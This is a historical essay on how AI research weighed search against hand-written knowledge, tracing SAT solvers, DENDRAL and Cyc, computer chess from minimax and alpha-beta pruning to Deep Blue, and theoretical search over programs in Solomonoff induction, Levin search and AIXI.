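In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to find out whether it is possible to colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. There are more than 10^2,355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers, yet the computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

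These solvers still fail on the worst cases. For example, because they learn by resolution, they cannot solve the mutilated checkerboard on large boards if they use the plain encoding. So whether a search explodes depends heavily on the particular problem and how it is represented, and much less on whether the problem belongs to an NP-complete class.

### Power or knowledge

In December 1970, Minsky and Papert explained to their sponsor, ARPA, why search programs were failing. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* describes a typical theorem-proving project. The program does a presentable job as long as someone carefully restricts the facts it works with, but it slows to what they call "an exponential stop" when given a wider range of facts.

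Minsky and Papert distinguished two theories about what to do. In the power theory, the answer is more computation, through new kinds of hardware, better versions of resolution or better strategies for exploring trees. In the knowledge theory, the answer is better ways to recognise, express and use what people know. They admitted that this division was a caricature and that nobody held either theory in its extreme form, but they clearly favoured the knowledge theory.

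Their main example was a mathematician who has to find the volume of an unusual object. The mathematician will probably try to cut it into familiar shapes, or to enclose it in one and subtract the difference. The advice to try these methods is crucial for finding the proof but never appears in it. A resolution program given only the axioms and theorems would therefore lack much of what a mathematician uses.

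They made the same point about ordinary life with a children's story in which a fox flatters a crow into singing so that the crow drops the meat it is holding. To answer whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice, a program needs knowledge of flattery, and before that, the knowledge that people say things for reasons other than to inform. Simplifying the story's sentences or giving the program more powerful logic doesn't help it answer.

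Minsky and Papert were convinced that "less than a million statements" of knowledge could give a powerful intelligence a good orientation to the real world, though they offered no calculation. They thought that assembling the knowledge would take many years, and that nobody should start until there were convincing small prototypes. One candidate was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which held conversations in English about a simulated table of coloured blocks. It could explain why it had moved a block and ask which pyramid the user meant. But they warned in the proposal that SHRDLU's vocabulary was very small, and that it would not do as well if the user changed the subject.

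Minsky and Papert complained that dozens or perhaps hundreds of people were working on deduction while almost everyone avoided the problem of knowledge. They compared this with the earlier enthusiasm for perceptrons, which they considered "a serious deflection", and they discouraged their students from working on resolution. They were also sure that someone could prove limits on how quickly resolution finds proofs. Armin Haken proved such a limit in 1985. Anyone who can count sees that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole among n holes, but Haken showed that the shortest resolution proofs of this grow exponentially with n.

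The proposal is a good argument that programs needed specific knowledge, but it doesn't show that they could do without search. "Try cutting it into familiar shapes" is itself a heuristic, because it may fail, and then the mathematician has to try something else. In practice, programmers who followed the knowledge theory had to write thousands of specialised heuristics instead of looking for a few general ones.

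### How DENDRAL worked

DENDRAL, a program that identified molecules, was the best example of what specific knowledge could do. Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began the project at Stanford in 1965, and the chemist Carl Djerassi later joined them. Skinner (2012) calls it AI's first significant success in a difficult scientific domain in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*.

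A chemist often knows which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are connected. A mass spectrometer breaks the molecules into fragments and records the masses of the pieces, and the chemist tries to work out which structure would break up in that way. DENDRAL did this in three stages:

1. **Plan.** Rules written with chemists looked for telltale patterns in the data and turned them into constraints, such as groups of atoms that the molecule must or must not contain.
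2. **Generate.** An algorithm of Lederberg's listed every structure that satisfied the constraints, without repeating any.
3. **Test.** Other rules predicted how each candidate would break up in the spectrometer. The program compared the predictions with the real data and ranked the candidates.

The planning stage saved most of the work. For example, a molecule might have 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. If the data show that two of the nitrogen's three bonds are to methyl groups (a carbon atom with three hydrogens), that rules out most structures. If a further measurement shows only one more methyl group in the molecule, the remaining carbon atoms must form a single unbranched chain, because every branch would end in another methyl group.

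| What the program knows | Possible structures |
|---|---|
| The atoms | 14,715,813 |
| Also, the nitrogen carries two methyl groups | 830,219 |
| Also, the rest contains exactly one methyl group | 1 |

Two facts about chemistry thus made the search feasible, which no plausible increase in computer speed could have done in the 1960s. DENDRAL still used the same basic method of generating candidates and testing them. Its team had to write new rules for each family of molecules, and the program contained no knowledge outside its narrow area of chemistry.

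Getting those rules out of chemists was slow. Experts can often interpret a spectrum without being able to state the rule they used, and textbooks leave out much of what practitioners know. A programmer would typically write down what a chemist said, run the program and show the chemist its mistakes. The chemist would then think of an exception or a missing condition, and they would start again. Feigenbaum came to regard this as the main bottleneck in building such programs.

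The Stanford group tried to automate part of the job with Meta-DENDRAL. It generated possible rules about which bonds break, tested them against molecules whose structures were known, and kept the rules that explained the data. It discovered some new rules for a small family of steroids, and chemists found these rules useful. So a program could acquire knowledge from examples, although people still had to supply the vocabulary for its rules.

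DENDRAL became the model for expert systems, programs that applied an expert's rules in a narrow field. Companies spent heavily on them in the 1980s. One of the most successful, XCON, chose the components for each computer ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation. It eventually needed over 10,000 rules, and many of them had to change as the products changed. Expert systems also failed badly outside their fields. A program for diagnosing skin diseases could diagnose a rusty car with measles, because it had no rule that cars don't catch diseases.

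### Why Newell and Simon kept search at the centre

Newell and Simon already knew about these difficulties in October 1975, when they still presented the heuristic search hypothesis as a basic law of the field in their Turing Award lecture. Their version of the hypothesis left plenty of room for knowledge.

They argued that search is fundamental to problem solving but that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. A problem is hard because a solver without enough intelligence would have to search a lot. A solver that knows enough goes straight towards the goal and searches only when its knowledge runs out. They pointed out that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, whereas programs explored up to a million and played worse. This was one reason they thought brute-force search was unpromising for chess.

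Newell and Simon saw three ways to reduce search. A program could reuse information from one part of a search in another, as satisfiability solvers later did. It could recognise patterns, each linked to a suggestion about what to do. They estimated that a chess master knows about 50,000 such patterns, far more than earlier researchers had expected. Here they came close to accepting what Dreyfus had observed about the player and the rook, but they did not conclude, as he had, that a computer couldn't do the same. A program could also choose a better representation, as in the mutilated checkerboard, though they admitted that how it would find one was still largely unexplored.

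That was a large gap in a theory of general intelligence. A programmer can supply the representation for chess or logic, but a machine that handles the same range of problems as people would constantly face problems that nobody had supplied a representation for. Newell and Simon expected the subject to get considerable attention over the next decade.

Newell and Simon judged that few of the programs performed at an expert level. The best-known exceptions they gave were DENDRAL and Samuel's checkers program, though including the second was generous given its results against champions. They rated programs as competent amateurs at chess, some kinds of theorem proving and many puzzles, but nowhere near human level at recognising scenes, understanding speech or moving a robot around. They suspected that people owed part of their advantage there to the specialised parallel circuitry of the eye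 and ear.

They remained confident partly because they saw no serious competitor. They listed the absence of specific rival hypotheses among the evidence for their broader claim that a symbol system has everything necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The rivals they considered came from psychology. Behaviourists explained behaviour by rewards and associations, and Gestalt psychologists by the perception of whole patterns, but neither group had shown that its mechanisms could perform a complex task. A perceptron was specific enough to run on a computer, but nobody had got one to perform a complex task either. In 1975, someone who doubted the search hypothesis could point to many failures but had no working alternative.

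### Whether knowledge had replaced search

In 1977 Ira Goldstein and Papert declared a paradigm shift in AI, from programs that searched with little knowledge of their subject to programs that relied on a great deal of it. On this view, intelligence consists mainly of large amounts of specific expertise, and a program falls back on search when it has too little.

In his 1983 history, Newell doubted that this was a paradigm shift. He agreed that knowledge had become much more important, but he found that the new programs still used heuristic search, except when their problems were extremely easy relative to the knowledge they had been given. He concluded that the field had broadened, and thought the argument was over by 1980.

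Newell also distinguished two kinds of search, both of which an intelligent system needs. A program searches a problem space for a solution, and it searches its own memory for knowledge that will help. The problem space can grow explosively because the program creates new possibilities as it searches. Memory search can avoid this growth because the memory already exists and can be organised for quick retrieval, like an index.

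Newell's account describes the programs better, since DENDRAL and most of the other expert systems did search. But Goldstein and Papert were right that the limits on progress had changed in an important way. Newell's efficient memory search requires someone to have filled the memory first. If a program's ability depends mostly on its knowledge, forecasts of general intelligence should depend less on the speed of computers and more on how much knowledge a machine needs and how fast people can write it down.

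### Cyc

The largest attempt to build a knowledge base by hand began in 1984. Douglas Lenat had written programs that searched for interesting mathematical concepts, and found that they stopped making discoveries once they had exhausted the rules he gave them. He decided that a machine needed common sense first, so his Cyc project, at a research consortium in Texas, hired people to write it down in a logical language. Lenat expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

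The team concentrated on facts too obvious for an encyclopedia to mention. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, they cannot remember events that have not happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. It was easy to leave out something important. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it had melted, because the team had entered that bronze remains bronze when it melts but had not thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

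By 1995 the project had taken about 100 person-years, and Cyc contained roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. It had reached the size Minsky and Papert thought sufficient, but it still couldn't learn independently. This isn't quite a fair test of their guess, because they also wanted the knowledge organised in the right way. But the interviewer in WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994) noted that Lenat's estimate had also risen, from one million rules to two million and then four million. Lenat blamed human ambiguity, which his team had drastically underestimated, and said another 20 to 40 million items would have to be added over the next decade.

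Adding knowledge also made the search problem worse, since every new statement can combine with those already there. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, believes that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. Cyc's general-purpose prover was too slow for most questions, so the team eventually wrote more than 1,000 special reasoning methods for particular kinds of question. Lenat later said that the system ran faster with the general prover turned off, and in 2010 the team turned it off for good. This supports Newell's view that a program with a lot of knowledge still has to search. It also suggests that much of the knowledge Cyc needed was about how to reason, as Minsky and Papert had said of the mathematician.

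Lenat described Cyc as largely complete in 2016, when a company called Lucid began selling it. One customer, the Cleveland Clinic, had a respectable use for it, though one far from a machine that educates itself. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the clinic was using Cyc to help find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request in ordinary English, and Cyc was supposed to explain why it selected each patient.

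Retrospective accounts differ on how much Cyc achieved. Yuxi Liu, in a 2025 essay excerpted by mjtsai in *Obituary for Cyc*, called the project a failure. Liu estimated that it had accumulated about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and taken 2,000 person-years of work. The breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. The AI researcher Ken Forbus, quoted by Marcus (2023) in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, was much more favourable. He said that Cyc was the first demonstration that symbolic representations could capture significant portions of common sense, and that it was still the most expressive system of its kind. His group had used Cyc's representations for decades. These judgements are compatible, because Cyc could be the best collection of hand-written common sense and still fail to produce general intelligence.

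Lenat asked in 1995 how far anyone would get with something simpler that lacked common sense. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), a group of more than 30 researchers that includes Forbus, think the question is still not conclusively settled. They regret that outsiders could access only a small fraction of Cyc, which made it hard for others to build on. They want a new, open collection of verified knowledge, because language models hold most of their knowledge implicitly and offer no formal guarantees about how they use it. They think it could help robots and systems that detect false information, which are their main examples.

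But their own review weakens the case that machines need hand-written common sense. Lenat had expected Cyc to be important for machine translation, speech understanding, spelling correction and searching for information. All of these improved greatly over the following 30 years, but hardly any of the improvement came from Cyc. Chaudhri and colleagues credit much of it to neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs, which mostly record simple relations between things such as people and places.

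## How brute force won at chess, 1957 to 1997

While expert systems were replacing general search with hand-written knowledge, the best chess programs stopped trying to pick out promising moves and examined every legal one. They got stronger as computers got faster. In 1997 a program built this way beat the world champion, but by then many AI researchers doubted that they could learn much about intelligence from the victory.

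Early AI researchers expected a successful chess program to reveal a great deal about intelligence. In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Shannon had chosen chess for much the same reason. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify his use of computer time on chess, called the game the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly.

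Chess was also convenient, as Ensmenger (2011) points out in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* Players already had a standard notation, a large stock of recorded games, a points system for valuing the pieces, and tournaments with settled rules. They also had numerical ratings, so a programmer could show how much a program had improved. Researchers working on language or deduction had no comparable set of tools.

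### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Nearly all chess programs of the period chose their moves by minimax, the method of working backwards that Shannon described in 1950. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions with its evaluation function, and higher scores are better for White:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
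|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +5 | +1 |
| B | −2, +6, +4 | −2 |
| C | +4, −1, +2 | −1 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest number in its row. White should therefore play A. Move B could lead to +6, but only if Black makes a mistake. In a deeper tree, the program works up from the bottom, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

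Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. After scoring A at +1, the program turns to B and finds that Black's first reply leads to −2. B can't be worth more than −2, so the program skips the other two replies. C's first reply leads to +4, so the program has to check the second, which leads to −1. That makes C worse than A, and the program can skip the third reply. It has scored six positions instead of nine. Several people had this idea independently in the late 1950s, including McCarthy and the team of Newell, Shaw and Simon.

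The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it had started with B, then C, then A, it would have scored all nine positions. In the ideal case, it always looks at the best move first, so it must check every reply to White's best move but needs only one good reply to rule out each of White's other moves. The possibilities therefore multiply by b only at every second turn, and the number of positions falls from b^d to about b^(d/2). When d is even, the exact number is 2b^(d/2) − 1, which is five in the small tree.

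Chess programmers call one player's turn a ply. With 35 moves per position, a four-ply search covers 1,500,625 positions without alpha-beta and 2,449 with it, if it always examines the best move first. Alpha-beta could save almost as much as Bernstein's seven-move filter, which left 2,401 positions, without the risk of missing the best move.

No program can order its moves perfectly, because it would have to know the best move in advance, but programs came fairly close. According to the Computer History Museum, alpha-beta cut the number of moves considered per chess position from 38 to about 6. Selective programs could use alpha-beta too, so selection still looked like a good idea in theory. With perfect ordering, Bernstein's program would have needed to examine only 97 positions.

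### What masters see

Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program, described in 1958, was even more selective than Bernstein's. It had a list of goals, such as keeping material balanced, controlling the centre and developing pieces. Each goal had its own procedure for proposing moves, so the program considered only moves that served a goal. It could also stop at the first move that was good enough. They thought that a chess program should find good moves for the right reasons, and that its scientific value depended on how well it simulated human thought. Their program was slow, though, and played poorly.

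Evidence about human players supported the selective approach. De Groot found that chess masters considered only a few dozen positions before moving and did not search much further ahead than weaker players. They differed far more in what they noticed at first sight. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, masters could rebuild most of it from memory.

To look more closely at what masters remember, Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave a master, a good amateur and a beginner two tasks. In one, the player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In the other, the player copied a position that stayed in view, while the experimenters recorded each glance at it. Chase and Simon used the glances and the pauses in recall to work out which pieces the players had perceived as a group.

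After one look at a board with about 25 pieces, the master typically placed 16 correctly from memory, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The master evidently recognised familiar groups of pieces and remembered each group as one item, rather than having a better memory in general. If a group also brings a suitable move to mind, a master can find good moves with little searching.

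The study tested only three players, and the master was out of practice. Later experiments by Fernand Gobet and Simon, in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, corrected one of its results by showing that masters remember random positions slightly better than weaker players do, though the difference is much smaller than with real positions. This fits the theory, since someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of them in a random position.

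The research gave programmers a target but no practical way to reach it. Simon's estimate of 50,000 patterns came from a computer simulation of players' memory, and other psychologists thought it too high. But writing even 5,000 patterns by hand, each with a sensible move attached, would have been a great deal of work. Chess masters, like DENDRAL's chemists, also could not state everything they knew.

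### Dropping the filter

The selective programs had some success. In 1967 MacHack, which Richard Greenblatt and others wrote at MIT, became the first program to beat a person in an official tournament game. It also beat Hubert Dreyfus, who had mocked an earlier program for losing to a ten-year-old. AI researchers were delighted, although Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player and his argument did not depend on his skill at chess.

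The best program of the early 1970s, called Chess, also searched selectively. Larry Atkin, Keith Gorlen and David Slate wrote it as students at Northwestern University, and it won the first three American computer championships. Slate and Atkin nevertheless thought it was full of weaknesses and would soon start losing. In 1973 they rewrote it and, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes them, "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching". The new version, Chess 4.0, considered every legal move, an approach they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm".

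Full-width search worked better because filters sometimes discard good moves. Suppose a filter keeps the best move 95% of the time. Over a game of 40 moves, the chance that it never discards the best move is 0.95^40, or about 13%, and that counts only the positions where the program chooses a move in the actual game. The filter also has to keep the opponent's best replies deeper in the tree, and strong players are good at finding replies that look bad at first. A full-width search misses nothing within its depth, but it can still make mistakes because of what lies just beyond. A program that searches six plies ahead may give up a pawn to delay the loss of a rook until the seventh ply, where the search no longer detects it.

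Chess 4.0 and its successors also examined moves in a good order. In a method called iterative deepening, they searched to one ply, then to two, then to three, and each time looked first at the move that had come out best in the previous search. If each search takes six times as long as the one before, all the earlier searches together add only about a fifth to the time of the last one. The programs also kept a table of positions they had examined, so that they did not have to analyse a position again when a different order of moves led to it.

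Two years after this change, Newell and Simon said in their Turing Award lecture that nothing in theory ruled out good chess by brute force, but that experience had made it "a much less promising direction" than it once was. The evidence for their view soon weakened. Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5 and CHESS 4.6* that early in 1976 Slate and Atkin put their program's strength at about 1800, the rating of a good club player. That year Chess 4.5 won all five of its games in a tournament against people rated between 1693 and 1784, where a player rated 1800 would expect to score about three points.

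The best programs were still well below the best human players. In 1968 the Scottish master David Levy had bet McCarthy and others that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and in 1978 he won the bet by beating Chess 4.7. Among programs, though, full-width search had nearly won out over selective search. At the 1980 world computer championship, a full-width machine called Belle tied with Chaos, one of the last strong selective programs, then beat it convincingly in a playoff. Tony Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that searching deeper more than makes up for knowing less, and adds that AI researchers were still reluctant to accept the idea.

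### What another ply was worth

Ken Thompson built Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories and designed its circuits only to play chess. According to *a short history of computer chess*, Belle's chips cost about $20,000, and it examined 180,000 positions per second when programs on million-dollar supercomputers examined 5,000. To measure how much playing strength depends on search depth, Thompson had Belle play copies of itself that searched less deeply.

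The results are in Elo points, the rating units that chess federations use. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. In the first experiment, which Thompson published in 1982, versions that searched three to eight plies each played 20 games against the version that searched one ply deeper. Each extra ply added 246 points on average. In the second, a year later, versions that searched four to nine plies all played one another, and an extra ply added 217 points.

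Searching one ply deeper took about five times as much computing, and each doubling of speed added roughly 100 rating points. The strength of minimax programs therefore grew with the number of doublings. Ensmenger is wrong to write that it grew linearly with processing power. A machine ten times as fast was a little over 300 points stronger, and the next 300 points needed another factor of ten because of the combinatorial explosion. But computer speed was also growing exponentially, so the programs improved at a fairly steady rate, which researchers in other parts of AI could not promise their sponsors.

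Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reanalysed Thompson's two experiments and five later ones and found that none had enough games per match for reliable conclusions. By the formula Heinz used, a program that wins 15 games out of 20 appears to be about 190 points stronger than its opponent, but the true difference could be anything from about 40 to 480. Heinz therefore had a commercial program, Fritz 6, play itself more than 17,000 times at depths of 5 to 12 plies. The deeper version always had the advantage, but that advantage shrank as both versions searched further, because the deeper version won a smaller share of games and more games ended in draws.

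The record of actual machines supports the same conclusion. Belle reached a rating of about 2250 in 1983, and Kasparov's was close to 2800 in 1997. If each doubling of speed added 100 points, a machine about 45 times as fast as Belle should have matched Kasparov. Deep Blue was about 1,000 times as fast, and it only narrowly beat him. This comparison is rough, because the two ratings come from different groups of players and six games are too few to measure Deep Blue's strength.

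Thompson's extrapolation was a much better forecast than most. In the early 1980s he estimated that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. He had measured how much stronger programs got with more speed. Newell and Simon had judged brute force by comparing the programs of their time with grandmasters, which did not show how much the programs would improve on faster machines.

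### Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu began designing chess chips as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. In 1988 his team's machine, Deep Thought, became the first to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), he recalled that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. IBM hired the team, whose machine lost a 1996 match to Kasparov 4–2. The team then redesigned the chip for a second match.

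Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane described the finished machine in a 2002 paper, *Deep Blue*. It had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chess chips, each able to examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The processors searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the rest. In practice the machine examined between 100 and 200 million positions per second. In three minutes it could search every line to about 12 plies, as deep as Thompson had thought necessary, and it followed forcing sequences such as checks and captures much further.

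The term "brute force" only partly describes Deep Blue. Its evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, from the safety of a king to a rook on an open file, and people had designed and weighted most of them by hand. For the second match, the team gave adding chess knowledge to the chip priority over speed. Grandmasters helped prepare its openings and find its weaknesses. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu attribute its success to several causes, including the evaluation function, the extended search of forcing lines and the speed. Still, the machine chose its moves by comparing an enormous number of positions, and nothing in it had been learned by playing.

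Deep Blue won the second match, held in New York in May 1997, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov won the first game. In the second he resigned in a position that may have been a draw, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, and he never recovered from the loss. After three draws, he lost the last game in 19 moves after allowing a strong sacrifice in the opening. If he had drawn the second game and the others had gone the same way, the match would have been tied. IBM soon dismantled the machine, so nobody found out how it would have done over a longer series.

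### What the win meant

Deep Blue's win surprised people in AI too. A year earlier, the Yale researcher Drew McDermott had told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he admitted his mistake and noted that many people were hurrying to explain that Deep Blue was not intelligent and that its victory did not matter for AI.

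One of them was the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. When the earlier version of Deep Blue won a game in 1996, he said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. In his view, Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. McDermott used the same comparison to argue that Deep Blue did think, since nobody denies that aeroplanes fly. Both accepted that Deep Blue played superb chess in a very different way from a person, and they disagreed mainly about the word "thinking".

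McCarthy's complaint was about research. In *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), he compared computer chess to a genetics in which everyone had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He thought that needing millions of times as much computation as a person showed how little anyone understood about intelligence. Chess programmers had neglected three things people do that he expected programs to need for harder problems:

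- People consider only the promising moves.
- They dismiss a move because a similar one failed in a similar position, whereas programs rejected the same moves millions of times.
- They divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and analyse each part mostly on its own.

To illustrate the third, McCarthy imagined chess on a board four times as wide. He expected people to play it almost as well as the ordinary game. A program with four times as many moves to consider would search fewer than nine plies deep with the computation that once took it to 12, and most of the lines it examined would jump pointlessly between distant parts of the board. He pointed out that Go, with up to 361 moves in a position, already had this problem, and that Go programs were weak.

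McCarthy was sure, correctly, that champion-level chess needed far less computing power than Deep Blue used, and he wanted tournaments that strictly limited it. The 2016 version of Stockfish, a free program whose evaluation function was still written by hand, would probably have matched Kasparov running on an ordinary home computer of the mid-1990s. Much of the improvement came from selective search, which programmers had brought back in a safer form. Programs that use it usually search unpromising moves less deeply at first, rather than discarding them, and search a move again if it turns out better than expected.

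Ensmenger argues more broadly that chess, and minimax in particular, came to dominate AI research and drew effort away from more productive ideas. He explains well why minimax spread among chess programmers. It was easy to write, tolerated errors, and fitted on the smallest machines. One program from 1976 took up only 1,024 bytes. But most leading AI laboratories spent the 1970s and 1980s on knowledge, language and expert systems, and the Computer History Museum describes chess programs as largely irrelevant to the wider field by 1997. McCarthy's experience also suggests that chess received little of the funding. In the 1970s he told an official at the Defense Department's research agency that a student's chess program had helped with recognising complex patterns, and the official asked that the student not mention the agency's support.

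Defenders of chess could say that it gave AI a public scale on which failure was obvious, which the field badly needed. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's proposed using chess ratings to measure how far AI still was from its goals. The ratings measured progress at chess very well, and they showed that most experts had been wrong to expect knowledge to beat speed, a question that argument had not settled. They could not measure progress towards general intelligence, because using them that way depended on an assumption about how a machine would come to play well.

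People play chess well by using general abilities, such as learning patterns and planning ahead. Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected that a strong chess program would need similar abilities, and would therefore be a step towards a general problem-solver. Deep Blue got the same results with chips that could generate only chess moves and an evaluation function that applied only to chess positions, so it could not have played even checkers.

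Some of Deep Blue's methods apply beyond chess, since minimax and alpha-beta work for any two-player game in which both sides see the whole position. To play well with them, a program also needs exact rules, so that it can simulate moves, a manageable number of moves to consider, and a fairly reliable way to score an unfinished game. Chess meets all three requirements, but Go lacks the last two. Drafting a sick-leave policy, which Simon had hoped computers would one day do, meets none of them.

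## General intelligence as search over programs, 1964 to 2014

Deep Blue's programmers gave it the rules of chess, so it could calculate what each move would lead to. A machine with general intelligence would often have to discover rules that nobody had written down. From 1964, a few theorists described this discovery as a search too, through all the programs that could have produced the machine's observations. Their theories need far too much computation to run, but they influenced what many people expected a generally intelligent machine to be like.

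### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, published a general theory of prediction in 1964. It treats observations as a string of binary digits, x, and asks which digit comes next. Every program whose output starts with x counts as a possible explanation. A program p with a length of ℓ(p) bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ(p), so each extra bit halves it. The total weight of the string is the sum over all such programs:

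ξ(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

The probability that the next digit is 1 is the share of this weight from programs that print a 1 next. Suppose only two programs fit the data, a 10-bit program that prints a 1 next and a 13-bit program that prints a 0. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9. This is a precise version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, that still gives complicated explanations some weight.

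Solomonoff proved that the method learns quickly, measured by the number of observations it needs. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a simple version of the guarantee. If the shortest program that prints an infinite sequence, such as the digits of π, is K bits long, then the method's squared errors over the whole sequence add up to at most ½ K ln 2. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability that the method gave to the correct digit. For a 100-bit program, the bound is about 34.7. Each time the method gives the correct digit a probability below one half, it adds more than 0.25 to the sum, so this can happen at most 138 times.

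No computer can carry out the method exactly. It would have to determine which programs eventually print the observed digits, and, as with McCarthy's tests, no general method can identify the programs that never finish.

### The cost of Levin's universal search

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a way for a computer to search through programs to solve problems whose solutions are quick to check. The short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two algorithms. If nobody knows which is faster, a computer can run both at half speed and finish in at most twice the time the faster one needs. Levin extended this to all programs by giving a program of ℓ bits a 2^−ℓ share of the computer's time.

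The computer works in rounds. In each round, it gives shorter programs more time and tests their outputs, then doubles the time limit and starts again with more programs. McCarthy's 1956 procedure also rotated among candidates, but Levin's time shares guarantee that if a program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check, the search succeeds within about 2^ℓ × t steps.

Suppose that t is a million steps and that the computer performs 10^18 steps per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers of the 2020s:

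| Length of the program | Steps in the search | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | about 10^21 | 19 minutes |
| 70 bits | about 10^27 | 37 years |
| 100 bits | about 10^36 | 40 billion years |

Someone who already had the 100-bit program could run it on the same machine in a trillionth of a second. One hundred bits is only about 12 characters of ordinary text.

Theorists nevertheless call the search optimal, because the factor 2^ℓ stays the same regardless of problem size. This definition of optimality excludes the constant, even though its size determines whether the method is usable. Computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber acknowledged in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that the constant "may be huge". Hutter found an algorithm that mostly replaces the factor with a fixed amount of initial computation, but Schmidhuber conceded in *The New AI* that constants of either kind can make such methods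 infeasible.

Schmidhuber's more practical versions reuse solutions to earlier problems. If the machine has already learned half of a 100-bit program from an easier problem, it has to find only the other 50 bits. Two searches of 19 minutes then replace one of 40 billion years, ignoring the short time needed to retrieve the stored half. Clicking dials helped Simon's burglar in the same way. But someone has to supply the problems in an order where each one helps solve the next. According to *Gigamachine* (2017), many systems aimed at general intelligence used some variant of Levin's search, as did Solomonoff's own later work.

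### How AIXI chooses an action

Solomonoff's method only predicts. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, then a colleague of Schmidhuber's, combined it with planning in a theoretical agent he called AIXI. The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent performs an action yₖ and receives a perception xₖ, which includes a reward rₖ. AIXI assumes that the environment is some unknown program q, and it chooses its action by this formula, where the square brackets show what each operation ranges over:

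yₖ = arg max[yₖ] Σ[xₖ] max[yₖ₊₁] Σ[xₖ₊₁] … max[yₘ] Σ[xₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ[q] 2^−ℓ(q)

The last sum covers every program that fits the agent's whole past and would output the imagined perceptions in response to the imagined actions. The part in parentheses adds up the rewards from now until a final cycle, m. The alternating "max" and "Σ" are evaluated backwards from the end, much as in minimax. The agent takes the best action at each of its own turns and a weighted average over the environment's possible replies, whereas minimax assumes the worst reply. "Arg max" picks the action with the highest resulting value.

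Suppose AIXI has one action left and two programs fit its past. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, pressing the left button earns 1 point and pressing the right earns nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the left button earns nothing and the right earns 10 points. The first program has four times the weight because it is two bits shorter, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected score is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points for the left button and 0.2 × 10 = 2 points for the right. AIXI therefore presses the right button, even though it will probably earn nothing.

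AIXI is uncomputable because it includes Solomonoff's sum. Even without that sum, the number of paths to consider would grow exponentially with each cycle of planning. With ten possible actions and ten possible perceptions per cycle, looking 20 cycles ahead involves 10^40 paths. Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. It needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle, so with a limit of 100 bits, each action would again take 40 billion years.

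### What Hutter claimed and what he proved

Hutter wrote that there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". By "unbiased" he meant that it assumes only that its environment follows some computable rule, which may involve chance. He ranked agents by the reward they can expect under the 2^−ℓ weights. AIXI maximises that expected reward, so it ranks first by definition. Hutter believed that this ranking captures intelligence, but had no proof.

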